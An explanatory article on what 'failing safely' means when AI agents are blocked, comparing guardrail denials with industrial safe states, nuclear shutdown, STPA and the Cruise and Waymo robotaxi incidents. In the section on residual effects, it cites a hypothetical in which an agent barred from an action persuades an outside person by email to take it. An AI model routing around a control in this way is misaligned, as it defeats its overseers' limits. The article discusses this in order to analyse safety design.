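# Safe failure in AI systems when blocked actions still have effects

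## What it means to fail safely, and what a block does

In engineering, a system fails safely if it ends up in a condition that does people little harm when part of it breaks or it meets a situation its designers did not plan for. People who build and test AI systems often count a refused request or a prevented action as a safe failure. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools, has to move a patient's repeat prescription to a new pharmacy. It cancels the order at the old pharmacy, and then a safety check blocks the order at the new one because people misuse the drug. The log records one dangerous action prevented, but the patient runs out of medicine because neither pharmacy has an active order.

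### Kinds of block

A block is any event that prevents a requested or proposed action. In a refusal, the model itself declines to answer or act. A denial comes from something outside the model, such as a permission rule, a server that rejects a login, or a guardrail. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or denies an agent's proposed actions before they run. A ban applies to a person or an account and keeps later requests from reaching the model. A stop halts a whole machine or process, as when an operator presses an emergency button.

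An agent's work passes through five stages. A person makes a request, and the model forms a plan. The model then proposes an action, usually as a tool call, which is an instruction to other software, such as to send a payment. The software executes the call, and this has effects in the world, some of them long after the call has finished. In a long task the middle stages repeat many times, so a block on the tenth action comes after nine others have had effects.

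| Kind of block | What imposes it | Where it acts | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The operator of the service | Before the request | Whatever the account did earlier |
| Refusal | The model | At the request, during planning, or before any later action | Nothing, or all the earlier steps |
| Denial | A guardrail, permission rule or server | Between the proposed action and its execution | All the earlier steps |
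| Stop | An operator or an automatic trigger | At any stage, including the middle of an execution | The earlier steps and part of the current one |

The same limit can be set in several of these places. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the AI company OpenAI, notes that a developer can build a restriction into the model, the company deploying the agent can hard-code it or have a monitoring system enforce it, and the user can set it too. The paper also suggests that agents "time out" periodically until a human reauthorises them. A time-out can happen at any point in a task, without a dangerous action triggering it.

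Once a message has gone out, a block can no longer stop it, and people can only repair or offset its effects. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from industry, universities and civil society groups, classifies sending communications, starting financial transactions and deleting data as irreversible, and work inside a test environment as reversible. The report recommends automatic monitors that watch an agent as it works and either halt it or hand the matter to a human when something looks wrong. Handing a blocked task to a human, instead of retrying or halting, is called escalation.

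### Words for what happens after a fault

Engineers have several terms for the behaviour of a system after a fault, and outside engineering people tend to run them together.

In a fail-safe design, the fault causes the safe condition. In many gas water heaters, the heat of the pilot flame holds the gas valve open, so the valve shuts when the flame goes out. Fail-closed and fail-open are narrower terms for controls that grant or withhold permission. A fail-closed control denies everything when it breaks, like a card terminal that declines every card after losing its connection to the bank. A fail-open control allows everything, like a car-park barrier that rises and stays up when the ticket machine breaks.

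Stopping is sometimes dangerous, so a fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a fault. For example, an airliner with two engines can fly on and land with one. Graceful degradation is a looser term for losing some functions while keeping others. A car whose engine computer detects a fault may enter "limp mode", which limits its power but leaves enough to reach a garage.

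Whether a control is fail-closed or fail-open depends on its mechanism, and an engineer can test it by cutting the power. Whether it is fail-safe depends on who is nearby and what they need from it. For example, some electric door locks need power to stay locked, so a power cut during a fire lets the people inside get out but also lets a thief get in. Locksmiths sell these as "fail-safe". A "fail-secure" lock needs power to open, so the same power cut keeps the thief out but also traps the people inside unless the door has another release. Safety (protecting the occupants) and security (keeping out intruders) require opposite defaults here.

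Better design can remove part of the conflict. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of such rules on a computer-security website, uses a shop's emergency exit as its illustration. Unlike a plain lock, the door lets insiders out in an emergency while keeping outsiders from entering. Guardrails for AI agents raise the same problem. If the guardrail's server goes down, a fail-closed design denies every action, including the one that would have reinstated the patient's old prescription.

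### Deny unless permitted

Computer security has mostly chosen to deny access by default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight principles for controlling access to stored data. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system grants no access except under conditions the designer specifies. An AI agent that may use only the tools on an approved list follows the same rule.

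Saltzer and Schroeder call this default safe for a narrower reason than the name suggests. Every large design contains mistakes. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out somebody who should have had access. This shows up in ordinary use, so they call it "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let in somebody who should have been kept out, and nobody may notice.

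This claim is about finding errors and does not imply that a refusal is harmless. Other passages of the paper suggest that it can do harm. According to the paper, if a file's owner revokes someone's access while that person is using it, the immediate withdrawal "may severely disrupt the user", though letting the person continue may also be unacceptable. The paper also counts unauthorised denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside unauthorised release and unauthorised modification of information. It offers all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

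The argument also depends on someone detecting false blocks, which are blocks of actions that would have been harmless. An employee who cannot open a file calls the help desk. But an AI agent that meets a false block may just try something else, and a person turned away by a chatbot may close the window without reporting it. These errors could stay hidden about as long as the ones that let intruders in, and then the 1975 reason for calling them safe no longer applies.

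### The assumption that a blocked action equals no action

Saltzer and Schroeder did not assert that a blocked action equals no action, though it is easy to infer this from "deny unless permitted". It is nearly true for a program that asks to read a file, since a denied read leaves the file as it was. It is also close to true where the harm lies in the output itself. For example, if an AI system never makes a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, most of the harm is avoided. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the EU's AI Act, prohibits AI systems that make such images. Its recitals list refusal training and runtime guardrails among the possible safeguards, and treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

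An agent acts many times over, on things that keep changing and among people who react. There the assumption can fail by five routes:

- A block can leave a task half finished, with the early steps in effect and the steps that would have completed or undone them missing.
- The agent still has its goal after a denial, and its next move may be worse than the action that the guardrail denied.
- The denial stays in the agent's context, which is the text that the model reads before each step, and may pass into its memory or into training data, where it can alter behaviour much later.
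- The person whom a system refuses or bans still has the need behind the request, and may go without help or look for it somewhere less safe.
- Blocks give information to anyone who is probing for the limits, and in large numbers they can overload the people who have to deal with them.

A residual effect of a block is a change in the world, the system or a person that remains or follows because of the blocked attempt.

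Shavit and colleagues described several of these routes in 2023. In one example, an agent arranging a five-person meeting has sent two invitations when somebody shuts it down. They propose that an agent prepare a fallback before it begins, such as a script that would tell the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. They concede that this gets harder as tasks grow more complex, and that a decent fallback might need another agent to carry it out. In another example, an agent that is barred from an action but allowed to send email persuades a person outside the system to take the action for it.

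OpenAI's paper describes overload as a staffing problem. In its example, a company's loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. When every copy of the chatbot fails at once, loan approvals stop because there are only enough employees to handle the usual 1%. Partnership on AI likewise warns that badly tuned monitoring may overwhelm users and operators. The OpenAI examples are hypothetical, so they show that developers had thought of these problems early, but not how often the problems occur.

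None of the five routes makes blocking a mistake. If a thief had forged the request to move the prescription, denying the new order could well have been worth considerable trouble. Judging a block requires comparing what followed with a baseline, meaning what would otherwise have happened, and the choice of baseline can change the verdict. One possible baseline is that the agent was allowed to carry on. Another is that nobody ever gave it the task, in which case the patient would still have had medicine at the weekend.

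### The wording of the AI Act and of NIST

Official texts rely on the idea of safe failure without settling which effects count. The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, a category that covers AI in listed sensitive fields and in certain regulated products. Under paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be able to intervene in it or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The Omnibus did not change this wording.

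Engineers use "safe state" to mean a condition of the whole system in which risk is acceptably low, though something may have to keep it low. The European Commission's *Article 3*, as it stood before the Omnibus, contains 68 definitions, but none of a safe state, a stop or a fail-safe. The opening recitals of the Omnibus explain changes to definitions concerning company sizes and the term "safety component".

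Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and one could build a definition of a safe state on that. It also defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to results such as death or serious damage to property, which could presumably include a harmful halt after a malfunction. The Act therefore mentions indirect harm, but Article 14 does not connect it to the stop button.

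The explanatory material adds little. Recital 75 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes "fail-safe plans" as mechanisms by which a system can safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries, without explaining what "safely" means. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, interprets paragraph 4(e) in its guide to Article 14 as requiring a way to deactivate the system. The guide also mentions, separately from the stop, a business continuity plan to restore the process the system was supporting. One of its worked examples is an insulin pump whose doses a doctor must approve. A patient who depends on such a pump will need insulin soon after somebody switches it off, so deactivation alone can hardly be the safe state.

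Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would be an obvious place to explain what a safe state is.

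The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Item 2.6 under "Measure" in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for a demonstration that a system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that "it can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The item does not define failing safely. It calls for metrics that reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times to failures, and a guardrail that denied the prescription order within a second would score well on most of them. Another item asks organisations to phase out AI systems in a way that does not increase risk, so NIST recognises that switching something off can do harm. It has not applied this point to failing safely, though it is revising the framework.

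## How nuclear, process and machine safety define a safe state

The AI Act mentions a "safe state" without defining it, but industrial engineers have a definition from IEC 61508. This International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a controller that stops a boiler's fuel supply when the pressure climbs too high. Chemical plants, refineries and paper mills use an adapted version, IEC 61511.

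### A state of the equipment

Part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of the standard, defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or "equipment under control", is the machine, plant or vehicle that could hurt somebody. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, and the standard defines risk the same way the AI Act does. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) uses the same wording for a safe state, but with "process" in place of "EUC".

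The definition covers the boiler but not the controller. In a coal-fired boiler, the controller can stop the coal feed on time, but the coal already on the grate will still heat the water. In the pharmacy example, the guardrail corresponds to the controller and the patient's supply of medicine to the boiler.

Both standards attach the same note to the definition. The equipment under control (EUC) may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on the way from a hazardous condition to the final safe state. In some situations a safe state "exists only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled", and this control may have to last for a short or an indefinite time.

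A chemical reactor in which two liquids give off heat as they mix has intermediate safe states. The operators first close the feed valve, which makes the reactor safe as long as the cooling water runs and the stirrer turns. When the remaining liquid has reacted and cooled, they can drain the vessel and then turn off the water. A crane that holds a steel plate with an electromagnet depends on continuous control. The people below are safe while the current flows, but an emergency button that cut all the power would drop the plate on them. The current can be turned off safely once the crane has lowered the plate to the floor.

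A safe state lasts for some time and can end, unlike a trip (an automatic shutdown by a protection system), which happens at one moment. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the safe state. IEC accordingly requires safety-related systems to achieve or maintain a safe state, and the current edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2017) keeps both verbs.

In machine safety, the safe way to stop an electric motor depends on what it drives. A glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric lists "safe torque off" among the stop functions for motor drives. This function prevents the motor from producing any turning force, which is enough to make a conveyor belt safe. On a hoist, however, the load will fall unless a brake holds it.

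IEC avoided building IEC 61508 on the term "fail safe". The introduction to the first edition, which the European standards body CENELEC (2001) adopted, explains that the concept may be valuable when engineers know how a system can fail and the system is fairly simple, but that the standard also covers very complex systems. An AI agent that can combine dozens of tools in any order is far from simple. The 2010 edition softened this position by letting designers use fail-safe principles if they meet the other requirements. IEC (2025) added definitions for artificial intelligence to a draft of the third edition, which is expected in early 2027 according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

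The word "unacceptable" is a weak point in the definition of a safe state. IEC defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this doesn't specify who must accept the risk. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, but Germans kept driving and so accepted the risk. By the standard's definition, German roads were therefore safe, as were every other country's, whatever the death rate. The objection also applies to blocked AI actions, because the company that sets a guardrail's threshold rarely bears the harm when a block leaves someone without medicine. Still, an engineer who uses the definition has to name a risk and a tolerable level for it, which isn't necessary for counting blocked actions.

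### Decay heat

In a nuclear reactor, the continuous control can last for years. The reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei in a chain reaction. In an emergency, control rods drop or shoot into the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction, which stops within seconds. But the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, and the control rods have no effect on this decay heat.

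The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out an approximation for it in the 1940s:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before the shutdown, t is the time since the shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a large reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat for a year, T is about 31.5 million. After one hour, t is 3,600, so the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference, 0.163, multiplied by 0.0622 gives about 1% of P₀, or 30 MW.

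The same calculation gives about 180 MW one second after the shutdown, 13 MW after a day and about 4 MW after 30 days. The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly because the exponent is small. Even 13 MW can boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour, and if nobody replaces that water, the fuel eventually melts.

On 11 March 2011 a powerful earthquake struck off the coast of Japan, and the three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the station off from the grid, so diesel generators started up to power the cooling. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Over the next three days all three reactors lost their cooling, and their cores melted. The automatic shutdowns had all succeeded, so a log of them alone would not have shown the meltdowns.

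In the unit 1 reactor, a fail-safe mechanism made the accident worse. The reactor had a backup cooling system that needed no pumps, because steam rose into a tank, condensed there and flowed back as water. Its designers wanted the valves to close if a pipe burst, and they made the circuit treat a loss of power as a burst pipe. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded that the flood had triggered this mechanism. The valves closed fully or almost fully, and the reactor lost its cooling.

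Closing those valves is the right response to a burst pipe but the wrong one when the reactor is intact and full of hot fuel. More generally, the IEC states in a note to its definition of a dangerous failure that a failure is dangerous only with regard to a given safety function. The same must be true of a safe failure.

### Hot and cold shutdown

Because of decay heat, regulators distinguish several kinds of shutdown. For pressurized water reactors, the most common type in the United States, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes them by the temperature of the cooling water. The chain reaction has stopped in both hot and cold shutdown, but the water is between 93 and 177 °C (200 and 350 °F) in hot shutdown and at or below 93 °C in cold shutdown.

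Water above 100 °C stays liquid only under pressure, so a large leak during hot shutdown can turn much of it to steam. In cold shutdown, the water is cool enough to stay liquid at atmospheric pressure. This gives the operators more time if something breaks, although they still have to pump the decay heat away.

American fire rules for older nuclear plants also set time limits. The operator must keep one complete set of the equipment needed to reach and hold hot shutdown free of fire damage. A fire may damage the equipment for cold shutdown, but the operator must be able to repair it within 72 hours. The rules thus treat hot shutdown as an intermediate safe state and cold shutdown as the final one.

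In December 2011 the Japanese government announced that the wrecked reactors at Fukushima had reached a "state of cold shutdown". They stayed below 100 °C only because workers kept injecting water into them.

### Why needless trips count as safe failures

Reliability engineers also describe some failures of protective equipment as "safe". In IEC 61508, as reproduced by Schneider Electric, a safe failure causes "spurious operation of the safety function" or makes it more likely. The IEC also calls this a "nuisance failure" or "spurious trip failure".

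If a boiler's pressure sensor sticks at a high reading, the controller shuts the boiler down even though the pressure is normal. This is a safe failure. If the sensor sticks at a normal reading, the boiler will keep running when the pressure rises too high, which is a dangerous failure. Engineers call a dangerous failure detected if an automatic test finds the fault, and undetected if the fault can stay hidden until the sensor is needed.

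The safe failure fraction is the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected:

Safe failure fraction = (S + DD) / (S + DD + DU)

S is the rate of safe failures, DD the rate of detected dangerous failures and DU the rate of undetected dangerous failures. Suppose a device has 600 safe failures, 300 detected dangerous failures and 100 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. Its safe failure fraction, (S + DD)/(S + DD + DU), is 900/1,000, or 90%. If a worse design adds 1,000 needless trips, which count as safe failures, the fraction rises to 1,900/2,000, or 95%, even though the device is no better at detecting dangerous pressure.

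The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 used this score to set how much backup hardware a plant needed. At the second strictest of the standard's four levels, the computer that triggers a trip had to keep working after two dangerous hardware faults if its score was between 60% and 90%, but after only one if its score was above 90%. The extra trips in the example would therefore have let the designer leave out a layer of backup.

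Critics of the measure point out that a trip can do harm. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, starts from the risk reduction that a safety function would achieve if it never failed, and then subtracts two quantities:

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

The left-hand side of Fowler's equation is the actual risk reduction. δR(l) covers occasions when the safety function fails to act, and δR(c) covers occasions when it acts wrongly or without need. Fowler treats δR(c) as a new source of risk because it would not exist without the safety function. A needless trip therefore lowers the risk reduction in the equation but raises the safe failure fraction. Fowler also concludes that studying how safety functions fail cannot, on its own, establish that the whole system is tolerably safe.

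Some of these hazards come from the shutdown itself. IEC gives the example of several units releasing gas to the same flare, the chimney where a plant burns off excess gas. Each release may be safe alone, but together they can create a hazard. Other hazards come from the restart, when temperatures and pressures change quickly and operators have a lot to do by hand. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery while workers were restarting a unit. That restart followed planned maintenance, but every needless trip also leads to a restart. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a plant's unplanned emergency shutdowns as a performance indicator, because each one disturbs the plant and could be the start of an accident.

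Defenders of the measure can reply that operators notice a needless trip at once, because the boiler stops, and somebody repairs the sensor. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for calling a wrongful denial of access safe. The fraction separates devices whose faults come to light from devices whose faults stay hidden, and hidden faults make protection fail when it is needed. Engineers must also separately calculate how likely the protection is to fail when needed, and extra trips do not improve that figure. The 2003 standard also required them to set a maximum rate of needless trips. According to IEC, the minimum requirements for backup hardware were meant to compensate for questionable assumptions and uncertain failure rates.

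IEC has since reduced the measure's role. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, a handbook summary, IEC stressed in the second edition that only failures that force a safe state count as safe. Designers can therefore no longer improve the fraction by adding parts whose failure has no effect. The second edition also introduced an alternative, Route 2H, which does not use the fraction if the system has enough backup hardware and users have supplied adequate data on real failures. IEC then removed the term from the process industries' standard, according to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*. A presentation by the engineering company ABB (2015) describes this as bringing the standard into line with Route 2H. However, IEC's machinery standard, IEC 62061, still has a clause on estimating the fraction, and IEC (2025) kept the calculation in the draft third edition of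 IEC 61508.

The defence is sound if people read the fraction as a measure of how many faults are revealed, but not if they read it as a measure of how little harm a device does, because the formula doesn't account for what happens after a trip. An AI guardrail scored this way could raise its score by blocking more harmless actions.

### Harm from an action that never comes

The safe failure fraction is calculated from component failures, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents happen while every part works as designed. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators thought it most likely that its sensors registered a jolt when the legs unfolded, and that the software treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

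Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with the losses that people want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw a diagram of what each person and component controls. For each control action, they identify when it could be unsafe and what could cause that, such as a missing signal or a controller's incorrect model of the plant's state.

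STPA defines four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to a reactor after a trip and to the agent that moves a patient's prescription.

| Type of unsafe control action | Reactor after a trip | Moving a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing an action that is needed | Nobody starts the cooling pumps | The new pharmacy never receives an order |
| Providing an action that creates a hazard | A circuit closes the valves of the backup cooling system | The agent orders twice the right dose |
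| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | Cooling starts after the fuel has begun to melt | The agent cancels the old order before the new pharmacy has confirmed |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The pumps stop while the core is still hot | A hold on the order continues after a pharmacist has checked it |

Any block takes an action away, so it can produce an unsafe control action of the type in the top row. Whether it does depends on the circumstances, which STPA requires the analysts to write down. "The guardrail denies the order" is incomplete because it leaves out the circumstances that make the denial hazardous, so the analysts would write "The guardrail denies the new order when the old one is no longer active." They can then turn this into a design rule, such as allowing the guardrail to deny the new order only if the old one is still active or a pharmacist has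 taken over the case.

The method does not produce probabilities, so analysts cannot use it to tell whether a rule of this kind would prevent more harm than it causes. The result also depends on what the diagram includes, so analysts who leave out the patient will probably miss the harm to the patient. An agent with broad access to a computer can take far more actions than a boiler controller, so listing them all is hard. But before any accident happens, the analysts can still examine the few actions whose absence would hurt somebody.

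### What engineers write down before a shutdown

IEC 61511 requires a plant's engineers to describe a shutdown in detail before they rely on it. Under the 2003 edition, they had to define the safe state for each safety function, how quickly the system had to reach it and how people would reset the system afterwards. They also had to record any special procedures for restarting. Once the system had put the process into a safe state, it had to keep the process there until someone started a reset, unless the engineers had specified otherwise.

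The engineers also had to plan for faults in the protection itself. If a test found a dangerous fault in an emergency valve that had no backup, the operators could put the process into a safe state or keep it running during the repair. If they kept it running, other measures had to reduce the risk by at least as much as the working system would have. The repair also had a time limit, based on an estimate that had to allow for travel, spare parts and service contracts. If the repair took longer than that, the operators had to take the action given in the specification for reaching a safe state. The current edition uses the term "compensating measure" for a planned, documented and temporary way of managing risk while the protection is impaired.

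A guardrail's log may record only that it blocked the order for the prescription. An engineer used to these standards would ask for at least four more things:

| What to specify | Reactor after a trip | Blocked prescription order |
|---|---|---|
| The end condition | Cold shutdown | The patient has medicine and one active order |
| The functions that must continue | Cooling, power for the pumps, and monitoring | The old order, or an emergency supply |
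| Who maintains them | The operators on shift | A named pharmacist who receives the case |
| For how long | Until the fuel no longer needs active cooling, often years | Until the pharmacist approves the new order or a doctor prescribes something else |

In the pharmacy example, nobody had the job in the third row. The old pharmacy had a valid cancellation and the new one had never heard of the patient, so neither had a reason to act.

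## When stopping is dangerous: driverless cars and robots

Once a driverless car has stopped, most of the danger comes from the traffic around it, whereas a nuclear reactor stays dangerous after a shutdown because of the heat inside it. If the car stops in the fast lane just past a bend, the next driver may not see it in time. The safety of the stop therefore depends on where the car ends up, how it gets there and how soon somebody moves it.

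### The minimal risk condition

The end state is usually called a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE International's document defining the levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the driving system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. An earlier edition, quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), required only "a condition", not a stop. Engineers call the driving that brings the car to this condition a minimal risk manoeuvre.

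A level 4 system, the kind that drives a robotaxi, has to reach this condition without human help. A level 3 system can hand over to a person in the driving seat. According to *dynamic driving task fallback*, a Connected Automated Driving glossary entry based on J3016, a level 3 system may be able to pull onto an empty shoulder by itself, but it cannot be relied on to do so everywhere it drives.

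Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in a minimal risk condition need not be objectively minimal, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. The IEC's definition of a safe state requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the definition of a minimal risk condition does not.

It is also unclear whether the driving system's own limitations excuse a bad stopping place. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best that the driving system can achieve with whatever still works. The "expected" condition is the best that a fully working system could achieve in the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions may be a stop in the lane. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may have to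 stop in its lane even though the shoulder is clear. It has then reached the attainable condition but not the expected one, so the driving system has failed. Without this distinction, a system that can only stop in its lane would always meet the definition.

Regulators have also left the end state open. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 of draft Regulation 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for the regulation, in which the possible end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. The rules set out when a car must reach an end state, but not which one or how.

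This gap affects what companies have to report. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal about the draft's reporting duties, notes that the text requires no report when a car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way there. A regulator who looked only at reported failures to reach the condition would miss a car standing in a live lane. Some passages of the UN drafts now use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

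### How a car chooses where to stop

Manufacturers' designs differ, but a driving system that can no longer continue normally has to get through roughly these steps:

1. It detects the problem, such as a failed sensor, a collision, heavy snow or a lost connection to the operator.
2. It checks what still works. A car that cannot steer can only brake in a straight line. To change lanes, it needs working sensors at the side and rear.
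3. It looks for stopping places within reach, such as the current lane, the shoulder, a side street or the depot. It should exclude places like railway crossings and the exits of fire stations.
4. It compares the risk of getting to each place with the risk of standing there.
5. It carries out the manoeuvre while checking that the choice still holds, because a cyclist may be using the shoulder.
6. Once stationary, it turns on the hazard lights, contacts the operator's staff and lets the passengers out if that is safe.

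*Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), classifies the possible manoeuvres and sets principles for choosing between them. Its first part specifies tests for the two simplest, a "straight stop" and an "in-lane stop".

The comparison in step 4 can be written as a simple sum:

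Total risk = M + s × T

The total risk of a stop is M + sT, where M is the risk of the manoeuvre, s is the risk per minute of standing where the car stops, and T is the number of minutes until the car moves again or somebody removes it. In an invented example, stopping in the lane has an M of 1 and an s of 1, while pulling over onto the shoulder has an M of 6 and an s of 0.1. If help comes in 3 minutes, stopping in the lane is safer, with a total of 4 against 6.3. If help takes 80 minutes, pulling over is safer, with a total of 14 against 81. Driving on to a depot has an even larger M but an s close to zero, and it suits a minor fault.

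To choose well, the system needs information about all three quantities. M depends on who is near the car, or under it, and on whether the sensors can detect them. Much of s depends on traffic speed and how far ahead drivers can see. T depends on how busy the operator's staff are, which the car cannot measure with its own sensors.

The right response to a fault also depends on the vehicle. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British vocabulary of automated driving, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway may steer to the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) might halt immediately.

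### Cruise: a stop, then a pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard, ran her over and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, and its report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines. The times in this table count from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

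| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, and braking at once would still avoid her |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving towards the kerb |
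| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect, with the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, with the pedestrian still under it |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It could have gone on for 30 metres, but it stopped because her body resisted the wheel and the software treated the resulting slip as a fault in the car's ability to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's follow-up paper, reports that she survived her severe injuries.

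The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second. After an ordinary side impact, clearing the lane would have been reasonable, because M would have been small and a stopped car blocks traffic. But with a person under the car, M was very large. The software had lost track of her, although a camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The technical analysis acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

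Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, even if this disrupts traffic. It should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. Remote staff connected within five seconds in this case, so a short wait would probably have prevented the dragging. A guardrail that blocked any movement after a collision until a person approved it would have had the same effect. This is a strong case for blocking because the harmful step was the manoeuvre that the designers had added for safety.

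The reason the car did not wait is less certain. Residents and officials in San Francisco had criticised Cruise for robotaxis that stopped and blocked the streets, including a long line of them in August 2023. Koopman suggests that this criticism could have led designers to make the cars move out of the way quickly, but offers this only as a possibility.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after a dispute over whether the company had disclosed the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. The technical analysis found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense. As in Leveson's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the components worked as designed, but the software represented the situation incorrectly.

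### Waymo: a queue for confirmation

Waiting for a remote human works only if one is available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go.

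The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that they formed a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. It eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to the depots in waves.

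The delays also affected emergency services. At a later city hearing, an official from San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management said its dispatchers had made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

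Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. Each request for a human check was defensible, since checking a dark junction can prevent a crash. The mistake was letting every car depend on the same limited group of people during the same emergency.

Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. The cars now receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In a broad outage, the company can also send instructions to the whole fleet. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director telling the hearing that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Sending fewer requests shortens the queue but also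 removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle dark junctions well on their own.

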